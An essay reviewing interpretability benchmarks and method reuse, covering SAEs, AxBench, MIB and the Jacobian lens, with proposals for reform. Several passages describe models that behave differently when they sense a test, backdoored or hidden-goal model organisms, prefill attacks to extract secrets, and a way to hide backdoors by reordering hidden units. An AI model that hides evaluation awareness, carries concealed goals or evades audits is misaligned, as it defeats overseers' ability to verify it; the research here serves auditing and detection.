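*SAEBench* ranks SAEs against one another, so an SAE could come first on every metric and still be worse than a much simpler method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other methods, including prompting and fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from the published labels of DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taking 500 for each layer they tested. Each method had to recognise a concept in a text, steer the model towards it, or both. For steering, a language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

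score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2 for instruction and fluency but 1 for the concept gets 1.5 overall. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" instead of answering.

Prompting averaged 0.894, and the three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. SAEs averaged 0.165, lower than difference in means (0.239), which compares activations on texts with and without the concept. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

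The difference in means scored 0.942 at recognising concepts and SAEs scored 0.695, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the SAEs' score rose to 0.917. A classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both recognising a concept and steering towards it. It scored 0.543 on steering, below all three kinds of fine-tuning but well above the difference in means, the next best method. People who design both a test and one of the methods it compares have an advantage even when they try to be fair, because they know what scores well on it. But Wu and colleagues also reported that ReFT-r1 scored below prompting, so the benchmark did not simply favour their own method.

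They conceded that the labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' poor scores. An automated process wrote the labels, and it tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Steering with a mislabelled latent will fail to produce the labelled concept, even if the latent has a clear effect of its own.

### Interpretability scores and steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a possible defense of SAEs, that those with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench's.

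Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs, was used to test whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores also steered better. Tau is 1 if the two scores rank every pair in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if there is no relationship. Here it was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, which is better than chance but not much help to someone choosing an SAE.

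The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820 active latents, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs and the estimates are too uncertain to show a real reversal.

Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues also looked for those with a larger effect. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next token, and kept those that produced the largest changes. Selecting latents this way improved steering scores by 53 percent over the best earlier selection rule. With these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

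This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the automated score to choose a steering tool, but less so for someone trying to understand a model. A latent can correctly show that the model has recognised a legal contract without being useful for making it write one. Both scores also depend on a language model's judgments, and errors in either set of judgments would weaken the correlation.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) addressed the problem of labels and called their results a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the 50 best matches. With these latents and labels, SAEs came close to the steering score AxBench had reported for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still scored below prompting.

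The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that suited the latents, whereas the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. But the gap between SAEs and prompting narrowed most on the part of the score that depends on the label, as expected if bad labels had been lowering the SAEs' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that plainly matched the concept but that the judge had scored zero.

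They doubt that SAEs will catch up with prompting, since developers train models specifically to follow prompts. They regard steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage, which makes it a poor choice for a product. They still think it is useful in research for checking whether a latent has the effect its label implies.

### Adding SAEs to the toolbox

In their 113-dataset probing study, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test more favorable to SAEs. They asked whether a practitioner who can already pick the best of several standard probes for each dataset would benefit from adding SAE probes to the set. SAEs can pass this test without beating the other methods in general, as long as they are the best choice often enough to raise the average.

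Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in conditions where standard probes might struggle. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. Flipped labels also make the practitioner's choice of probe unreliable, because the data used to choose contain errors too. They therefore compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard classifier, and again found no meaningful advantage.

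The sae-probes metric, which performed best in Chanin's audit, uses these datasets. Its rankings of SAEs against each other are among the most dependable available, which helps researchers who have already decided to train an SAE. Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes on the same datasets helps researchers decide whether to train one at all, because it shows that even a good SAE may add nothing to the methods they already had.

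Neither AxBench nor the probing study refutes the best remaining argument for SAEs, that they can discover concepts nobody was looking for. In both, the researchers start with a concept and test whether each method can find it or act on it. A benchmark for discovery would be harder to build, because its designers would need to know which concepts were there to discover and hide them from the people using the tools.

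### MIB and circuits

Some interpretability methods look for a circuit, the set of components and connections in a model that carries out a task. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers usually judged new circuit-finding methods with improvised tests, and built a shared test. In one of its tasks, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

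To score a circuit, they leave it alone and replace the activations everywhere else with those from a different sentence. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything replaced) / (full model's preference − preference with everything replaced)

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 units above the alternative, the circuit alone scores it 3 units above, and the fully replaced model scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 0.75. A bigger circuit usually has higher faithfulness, and a circuit containing the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 without explaining anything. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and combine the results. This stops authors from reporting only the size that makes their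 method look best.

A second part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as a step in a calculation. A method trained on labelled examples did best, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. These results came out more than a year before Cammarata's essay revived the argument that researchers could study neurons directly.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has public leaderboards, but its designers keep some of the test data private so that entrants can't tune their methods to it. Two of its four tasks were already popular with researchers. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because few people had studied them, and a field that keeps returning to the same examples may improve only on those examples. They took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

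Outside researchers have since entered the leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, substantially improved results in finding variables. Leaderboards are meant to encourage such improvements, but a more flexible method also has more freedom to construct the variable it is meant to find. Although testing on unseen data guards against simple memorisation, a higher score could still come from a more powerful fitting procedure rather than a better account of the model.

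### Can a benchmark keep interpretability honest?

The best argument for benchmarks is that they have produced results their own authors might not have wanted. Nanda, for example, co-authored several SAE variants, but also SAEBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Shared tests make a weak method much harder to hide, because its author no longer chooses the metrics, baselines and examples.

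The comparison with image classification makes interpretability benchmarks look better than they are, however. The labels on photographs are close to what users want, so a classifier with a higher score is better at recognising what the photographs show. A higher SCR score could mean that researchers had stopped training an SAE too early. If they had spent a year improving SAEs on that metric, they might have made them worse while reporting progress. Mueller and colleagues accept that a benchmark is a claim about what matters to a field, and that the claim can be wrong.

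Researchers can create a ground truth by building the answer into the model. Chanin did this with artificial activations, and Mueller and colleagues included a model trained to use a known circuit. But ordinary models, where the answer is unknown, may not work the same way. Even among Chanin's artificial activations, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, depending on how often the features fired and how widely their strengths varied. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so the figures are imprecise, but a researcher who had tested only the version with the 0.90 correlation would have recommended the metric.

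AxBench and the probing study avoid this difficulty because researchers can check whether a model's output is about baseball, or whether a classifier has sorted texts correctly, without knowing the model's true features. They also include baselines that people might use. Both are good reasons to trust them more than the SAE rankings. However, they measure control and detection, and a method could be excellent at both while researchers still learn little from it about how the model works.

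Benchmarks have not reduced the supply of new techniques either. SAEBench introduced two new metrics, AxBench a new steering method, Wang and colleagues a new way of choosing latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen a new way of labelling them. Some of these are useful, and people who find a fault naturally propose a repair. But the main results of all four papers are facts about methods. If a researcher used an existing SAE to discover something surprising about Gemma, there would be no leaderboard for that finding.

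## How far published methods are reused

A method can score well on a benchmark and still go unused. The fourth premise of the complaint is that other people seldom use new variants to learn or do anything. Researchers may cite a paper, run its method as a comparison, use the method to answer a question about a model, or use it for a purpose outside interpretability. Only the last two are reuse, but citation counts include all four.

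Suppose 100 papers cite a new SAE variant. Seventy only list it as related work, 20 run it to show that their own variant scores better, eight use it to study a model, and two use it to fix a product. Only the last ten reuse the variant for more than comparison. The citation count also excludes any company that uses the variant without publishing.

### Citations and a survey

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach and colleagues tried to look beyond citation counts to understand interpretability's influence on language research. They collected every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading computational linguistics conferences, along with the papers that these cited or that cited them. This gave a network of 185,384 papers, which they sorted into subfields with a trained classifier. They also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability,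 and annotated the titles and abstracts of several hundred influential papers.

In the citation network, a random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same conferences 57.1 percent of the time. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields, which was not unusual. In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents considered interpretability work important. Among those outside the field, 60 percent said they had got research ideas from it and 65 percent said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that progress in language research would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did.

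Other papers cited the influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach and Mor Geva from the 2024 study, later called the influence "predominantly conceptual" because most citing papers do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

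These two readings are compatible, since a researcher can learn about language models from a paper without changing how they build them. Conceptual influence can also lead to practical work later. Over a third of the papers from outside interpretability research that drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias.

Among the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, 40 percent were mainly analyses and 26 percent proposed new methods. These figures fit the view that researchers get more from findings than from tools, but they don't measure how often researchers reuse a typical tool. The citation network behind these figures ends in 2023, before the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and its starting set leaves out NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the blogs where much of the SAE work appeared. Nobody seems to have published a similar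 count for the years since.

### Practitioners

Only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey can't show whether engineers use interpretability tools. Orgad and colleagues think engineers rarely do. They write that people outside the interpretability community often lack the expertise to use these tools, citing a 2023 study of machine-learning practitioners by Ashtari and colleagues. A user has to understand a model's internals and learn specialised software, and will seldom bother if prompting works.

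Orgad and colleagues list some successes, which they describe as a small fraction of the literature. One involves influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabelled examples. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to find training data that was harming a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Both successes are uses outside interpretability that didn't involve a new sparse autoencoder.

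### Tools in Anthropic's audits

AI companies sometimes describe the tools they used to examine a model before releasing it. Anthropic's audits have involved several kinds:

| Model | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Difference in means | Suppress the model's recognition of tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Natural language autoencoders | Find unspoken beliefs that a conversation was a test |
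| Claude Mythos Preview | SAE latents, gradient attribution, suppression of internal representations | Explain suspicious behaviour and look for unspoken awareness of tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | An investigator equipped with interpretability tools | Score how far awareness of a test affected the model's choices |

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card (the report a company publishes with a new model), the latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic picked out the important ones with gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a latent were slightly stronger.

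The audit gave Anthropic information it could not have got by reading the model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, breaks the results down by conversation turn. In 6.5 percent of turns, only the activations suggested that the model suspected a test. In 0.8 percent only the output did, and in 0.3 percent both did. In another 9.4 percent the internal evidence was ambiguous. If these readings are right, someone reading only the output would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations and studied the effect.

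Anthropic was using an SAE to audit a frontier model about a year after DeepMind's team decided to give SAEs less priority. This is evidence that SAEs as a family are useful, but not that the improvements in any particular variant mattered.

For Mythos 5.2, the investigator reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Of these transcripts, 43 percent scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 had produced such an estimate with a much simpler tool.

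A list like this is limited evidence of reuse. Anthropic's own researchers developed natural language autoencoders and did much of the early work on SAEs, so some of these cases show people using their own inventions. Anthropic also chooses what to describe, and is less likely to mention a tool that found nothing. An auditor's use of a tool also doesn't show that one requiring fewer resources would have failed.

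### The Jacobian lens and its finding

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is recent enough that a reader can follow nearly everything that has happened since its publication. It is one of a family of tools that translate a model's intermediate activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an activation from the middle of the network. This works badly if the later layers would have transformed the activation first.

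In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a correction for each layer and found the resulting tuned lens more reliable than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters. They trained the corrections to match the model's final output, and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who invented the J-lens, argue that the tuned lens therefore tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it.

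For the J-lens, researchers make a table *J* for each layer. It records how the final activations change when the activation at that layer changes slightly, averaged over many prompts and over current and later positions in the text. They then use it to translate an activation *h*:

readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same formula without *J*.

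For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and the output layer uses the first to score "the" and the second to score "basketball". A middle layer stores the concept of basketball as (1, 0), which later layers turn into (0, 3). Applying the logit lens to (1, 0) gives "the". Multiplying by *J* first gives (0, 3), so the readout is "basketball".

Anthropic published the method and a finding together in July 2026, and its *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the finding for general readers. Gurnee and colleagues reported that, in a band of middle layers, a model holds a small, changing set of concepts that it could put into words but often doesn't. They compared this to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of the information people are conscious of and can report. When they replaced one intermediate concept with another, the model's final answer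 changed, so the readouts identified concepts that affected the answer.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache took the comparison seriously enough to write a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In it, they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to them. The report thus influenced researchers outside interpretability, though Anthropic had involved them before publication. They were also interested in the workspace and had no particular need for a new lens.

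### Is refinement reuse?

The first improvement to the J-lens came within weeks, in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank and colleagues, 2026). J-lens readouts from early layers were full of meaningless tokens. Blank and colleagues suspected that errors built up as the calculation of *J* went back through the network, so they changed the calculation to limit these errors. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The R-lens did no better on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

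Researchers can improve a lens without using it to learn about models, but Blank and colleagues did learn something about them. The R-lens found concepts in early layers that a model could put into words. The J-lens readouts there were noisy, which could have meant that those layers contained no such concepts. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept caused more wrong answers than removing the J-lens direction. Blank and colleagues concede that most of these concepts also appear in later layers, where the J-lens picks them up, so the R-lens is mainly useful for tracking when a concept appears.

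Ayonrinde and Lindsey published the J++ lens in October, building on the R-lens. Lindsey had helped create the original, so this reuse came partly from its inventors. They fitted the new lens using tasks with a hidden intermediate step, such as asking how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where the lens should show "heart". They also evaluated it on surfacing intermediate steps, so success on a different kind of task would be more convincing.

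Other researchers have worked on the lens itself. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analysed its mathematics and proposed another improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the lens shows single tokens, so a researcher who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or something else beginning with those letters. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to longer expressions. This work is not itself reuse, although it may help people who use the lens.

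### Questions other people have asked with it

By November 2026 researchers had also applied the J-lens to questions not about lenses. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) investigates whether a model privately rejects a false statement in its prompt. The researchers counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the J-lens readouts, and found no evidence of hidden disbelief.

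That result depends on whether the lens would have revealed any disbelief that was present. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts, so it could miss doubt that a model represents in some other way. The paper contains no application of its own, but its theory helps readers judge the finding.

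The choice of lens has sometimes made little difference to the result. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines why models with web search ignore what they retrieve, for example when a page names a different football club from the one the model has memorized. Just before the final layer, the logit lens matched the model's own answer 85.1 percent of the time and the J-lens 85.6 percent. Adding the page moved the clubs' scores in the same directions under both lenses, but further under the J-lens. The two lenses are bound to give similar results so close to the output, so this comparison was unlikely to show an advantage for the J-lens.

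The J-lens made more difference in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. One model wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere", without using the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word, though weakly.

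The lens is only a few months old but has already been applied to a wide range of subjects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses it to compare language models with vision models, and finds that their representations approximately match after a rotation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe how a chatbot's persona changes with the language of the conversation. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies it to collusion between AI agents, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the lens's readouts can predict unspoken awareness of being evaluated in a model built for the purpose.

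Backdoor detection is closer to a practical use. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, such as a habit of bringing up a particular topic. They compared each copy's weights with the original model's and translated the main differences into ranked lists of tokens.

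With the J++ lens as translator, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The word ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and higher than with the J-lens in 11. Since Ayonrinde and Lindsey had not designed their lens for backdoors, this is outside evidence of a kind that most SAE variants lack. The result also suggests that refining the J-lens was worthwhile, because the original often ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers.

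Petrowitsch and colleagues reuse someone else's method, but their paper is still a method paper. They planted the backdoors themselves, so they discovered nothing about a model already in use. They also do not claim to have built a complete detector. Their score requires knowing the target word in advance, which a real auditor would have to work out from the lists. An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the method by reordering the network's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

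Not every attempt to reuse the J-lens succeeded. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. GPT-2 may be too small or too old, but a researcher planning to use the lens on a similar model should first check that it works there.

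### Shared tools

Researchers can use the J-lens without building one, because Anthropic released the code and Neuronpedia provides fitted lenses for many open models. *U-Space* (2026), on where a model's uncertainty comes from, used released lenses for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and *REVEAL* (2026), on steering AI agents, also used ready-made lenses. *jspace-lenses* offers lenses for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 from an independent open replication. The download page for Neuronpedia's lenses, *Jacobian Lens*, has a notice that the site does not track downloads, so even the people who share the lenses can't easily count their users.

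Shared tools show most clearly that people use what the field produces. TransformerLens is a software library for reading and changing the activations of open models, and many interpretability experiments run on it, whichever method the researchers favour. Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, let other researchers test SAEs on a large scale without paying to train them. Wu and colleagues, for example, took their concepts for AxBench from its labels.

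DeepMind trained the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope with JumpReLU, one of the variants whose original paper contained no finding about a model. Other researchers then used the variant, but mainly because DeepMind had given those SAEs away. These researchers had not necessarily chosen JumpReLU over TopK, and might have done equally well with either.

### When low reuse is a fault

Most methods in any field go unused, but the few that succeed may still save more work than it took to develop them all. For example, if 40 variants take three months of work each and only one is ever used, that one must save more than 120 months for the effort to be worthwhile. It would save 200 months if 100 researchers each saved two months, but only 80 months if 40 researchers did.

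The number of failures is the same in both cases, so it matters more how much people gain from the successes and whether they would have gained more from the same work on something else. The SAEBench results are therefore stronger evidence against SAE variants than a low number of users would be, because variants designed to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on other measures. People gain little by switching to the best of 40 variants if it is barely better than the one they already had.

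The quick uptake of the J-lens shows that interpretability researchers will adopt a new method when they see a use for it. The finding published with it may not explain this uptake, because the method had other advantages. A well-known company released it with working code, and *U-Space* reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten prompts outperformed the older alternatives. SAEs take far more compute to train. A fair test of whether findings encourage reuse would compare methods with similar compute requirements and publicity, some published with a finding and some without.

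A measure of reuse would also have to allow enough time for researchers to adopt a method. Robotics researchers were still finding new uses for influence functions eight years after Koh and Liang's paper, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) variants of 2024 are only two years old.

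## Requiring a worked application, and other reforms

A method is easier to adopt when its authors have already applied it. The usual response to the complaint that publishing favors new methods over findings is therefore to ask for a worked application in every method paper.

### What authors would have to show

The requirement would apply to papers whose main contribution is a new or modified technique. The authors would name a question about a particular model, or a problem that somebody wants to solve, and apply their method to it. They would also run the simplest methods that might do the same job, on the same data and tuned with similar care, and report every result. The application would succeed if the new method outperformed them. A modified technique would also have to outperform the version it was based on, since the credit might otherwise belong to the older method.

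The right baselines depend on what the method is for. A method for changing a model's behaviour should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, and a method for detecting a concept with a linear probe and a classifier that only counts words. If the aim is to explain odd behaviour, the obvious baselines are reading the model's chain of thought and asking the model questions.

Venues could adopt the requirement in weaker or stronger forms. They could tell reviewers to count an application in a paper's favour, require authors who leave one out to explain why, or reject any method paper without one. Reviewers would apply the rule, and the senior reviewers who oversee them would have to step in if a reviewer ignored it. Merely encouraging applications might change little, since the main venues' written rules already welcome new insights from old methods.

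None of the critics discussed so far propose requiring a worked application in every paper. Orgad and colleagues want the field to use actionability as a criterion for judging research, but they don't ask every paper to be actionable. The DeepMind team's advice is meant for researchers choosing projects rather than conferences selecting papers.

Some authors have met the standard without a rule requiring it. Potts mentions that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed an attribution method, a way of tracing which parts of an input a network responds to. They used it to find an image classifier that beat the best existing ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

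### Orgad and colleagues' checklist

Orgad and colleagues think that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria rather than methods. They end their paper with a six-point checklist for researchers:

1. Define a clear goal, meaning a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, since a developer, a doctor and a regulator need different kinds of explanation.
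3. Propose concrete actions that the results would allow somebody to take.
4. Validate the proposal by carrying out the action, where possible, and showing its effects.
5. Evaluate in realistic settings, including large models and data that is not synthetic.
6. Use metrics suited to the action. The method should beat standard baselines, work across models and settings, leave unrelated abilities intact and give explanations that the audience can use.

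Authors could satisfy the first three points by rewriting their introduction. The others need experiments, and the sixth may need a lot of them.

The demand for standard baselines responds to what Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Suppose a new SAE steers a model better than ten older SAEs. A developer who wants the model to refuse dangerous requests more often still doesn't know whether to use it, because a carefully written prompt or a little fine-tuning might work better. Orgad and colleagues would measure the method by how much it improves on those simpler options. Prompting did far better than SAEs on AxBench, so by that measure even an SAE that beat all the others there could be the wrong choice.

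Some of the tests that Orgad and colleagues propose are about understanding as much as control. If a researcher claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when it sorts a list, intervening on that part should reliably swap two chosen items in the output. If a neuron specifically controls the sentiment of a review, altering it should change the tone but not the facts. They argue that such demonstrations also make a claim more credible, because a pattern that came from the analysis rather than the model would be unlikely to give this kind of control. Even someone who cares only about the science therefore has a reason to want applications.

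Explanations meant for people are harder to test. The natural measure is whether users, such as doctors, make better or faster decisions with the explanation than without it. Orgad and colleagues note that earlier work suggests explanations don't reliably help. Measuring this takes an experiment with human subjects, which could easily cost more than developing the method, so a conference that required one would lose many reasonable papers.

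### The DeepMind team's working rules

Nanda, Engels and colleagues start earlier, with the choice of project. They tell researchers to pick a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task on today's models that gives objective feedback on progress towards it. Their examples include finding the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

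The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing, reading the chain of thought and prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team was surprised to find that this was the best available way to get secret knowledge out of a model. It wants researchers to design a new method only when the standard ones have fallen short on a well-motivated task. A complicated method is welcome if it verifiably works, but each added part brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs.

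Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can do so for a limited time. The DeepMind team aims to have a good idea within two weeks of whether a direction is working. During that time its members can ignore proxy tasks, but every few days they stop to ask what the big idea is and whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they look for a task on which their insight makes a difference, which they may choose after seeing the results. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, they take that as a bad sign. They advise extending the time only once, and talking to somebody outside the project before deciding.

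The team is happy for people to treat the limit as a reminder to check in after two weeks, and accepts that some areas, such as designing new model architectures, take longer. It also supports work on datasets and software that other people's projects need.

Researchers who follow these rules could easily supply a worked application, because they would already have a task and a record of how the standard methods performed on it before they invented a new one. The requirement would mainly burden people who start with an idea for a technique and look for a use afterwards.

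### An imagined SAE paper

Suppose a team modifies the BatchTopK SAE and gets 5 percent lower reconstruction error at every level of sparsity on an open language model. In the usual paper, the team would plot the trade-off curve, report the loss recovered, show that the latents are about as interpretable as before and display a few with attractive labels. They would claim a Pareto improvement and suggest that better SAEs could help auditors find hidden behaviour in models.

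Under the requirement, the team would have to test that last suggestion. It could fine-tune 60 copies of the model, each with a different hidden habit, such as recommending one particular airline whenever a user mentions travel. AI agents that don't know the habits would then investigate each copy for the same length of time. They would have only prompting and prefill attacks for 20 copies, those plus the ordinary BatchTopK SAE for another 20, and those plus the new variant for the last 20. Some untouched copies, mixed in at random, would show how often the agents reported a habit that wasn't there.

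If the agents found 12 habits by prompting alone, 13 with BatchTopK and 13 with the new variant, the lower error would have made no visible difference to the audit. The team could still report the lower error as an engineering result, but it would have to drop the suggestion about auditors. Many readers would find the revised paper more useful than the original because it would save them from switching to the new variant.

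Now suppose the agents found 12 habits with BatchTopK and 18 with the variant. Two equally good tools would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5 percent of the time, according to a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test). The team would need more copies to be confident that the variant is better. It should also look at the habits that agents found only with the variant and check whether BatchTopK had missed the relevant concept or represented it misleadingly. If it had done neither, the extra successes might have nothing to do with the change in design.

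Even a clear success would not be a finding about a model, because the team planted the habits. It would be a finding if agents then used the variant to discover a real habit in a model that nobody had tampered with. A worked application is easier to achieve than a finding, and it has the advantage that the researchers know the right answer.

The strictest form of the rule would have counted against some papers that proved useful. The JumpReLU SAE paper had no application of this kind, but DeepMind later used the design for Gemma Scope, its free collection of SAEs. Rejecting the paper would not have stopped DeepMind from releasing them. Conferences control who gets credit for a method much more than who gets to use it, which limits how much harm or good any such rule could do.

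A reviewer who applied the requirement strictly might reject the Matryoshka SAE paper because its designers compared the method mainly with other SAEs, even though it reduced absorption. Rejecting a repair that makes a popular tool less misleading would be odd, so a sensible rule would accept such a repair in place of an application.

### Token demonstrations

The most common worry about requiring a worked application is that authors would add a weak demonstration to satisfy reviewers. They can choose a task that suits their method. They also choose the baselines, and can spend far more time tuning their own method than the prompt they compare it with. If they try five unrelated tasks on which the method has no real advantage, and test each at the usual 5 percent level, they have about a 23 percent chance of at least one false success.

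Reviewers could ask authors to report every task they tried, and to use somebody else's task where a suitable one exists. They could also ask for the exact baseline prompts, which take up little space and which sceptical readers can try to improve. These requirements wouldn't catch a determined cheat, but even a weak demonstration is much easier to criticise than a remark that a method "may be useful for safety".

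Requiring a worked application could also hurt honest authors most. A reviewer with a checklist might reject a paper for reporting that its method narrowly lost to prompting, even though that result is valuable to readers. If venues accept only successful applications, they will encourage authors to keep searching until they find one. It would be better to require a serious attempt with fair baselines and to accept the paper whatever the result, provided the method is interesting for some other reason.

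### Proxy tasks as targets

Researchers can also overfit to a proxy task, just as they did to reconstruction error. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede this and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Their example is a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss strategic deception.

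One of the DeepMind team's favourite tasks had a similar weakness. Sam Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then asked other researchers to discover it. These researchers had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones used for the fine-tuning, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search through the documents. The DeepMind team still considers the exercise great work, but doubts that such a search would work on a model with a real hidden goal.

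Later researchers removed this shortcut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders can succeed at a similar investigation without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Proxy tasks can improve in this way because people can see how a solution worked and object that it wouldn't generalize. It is much harder to see what is wrong with a reconstruction error of 0.12.

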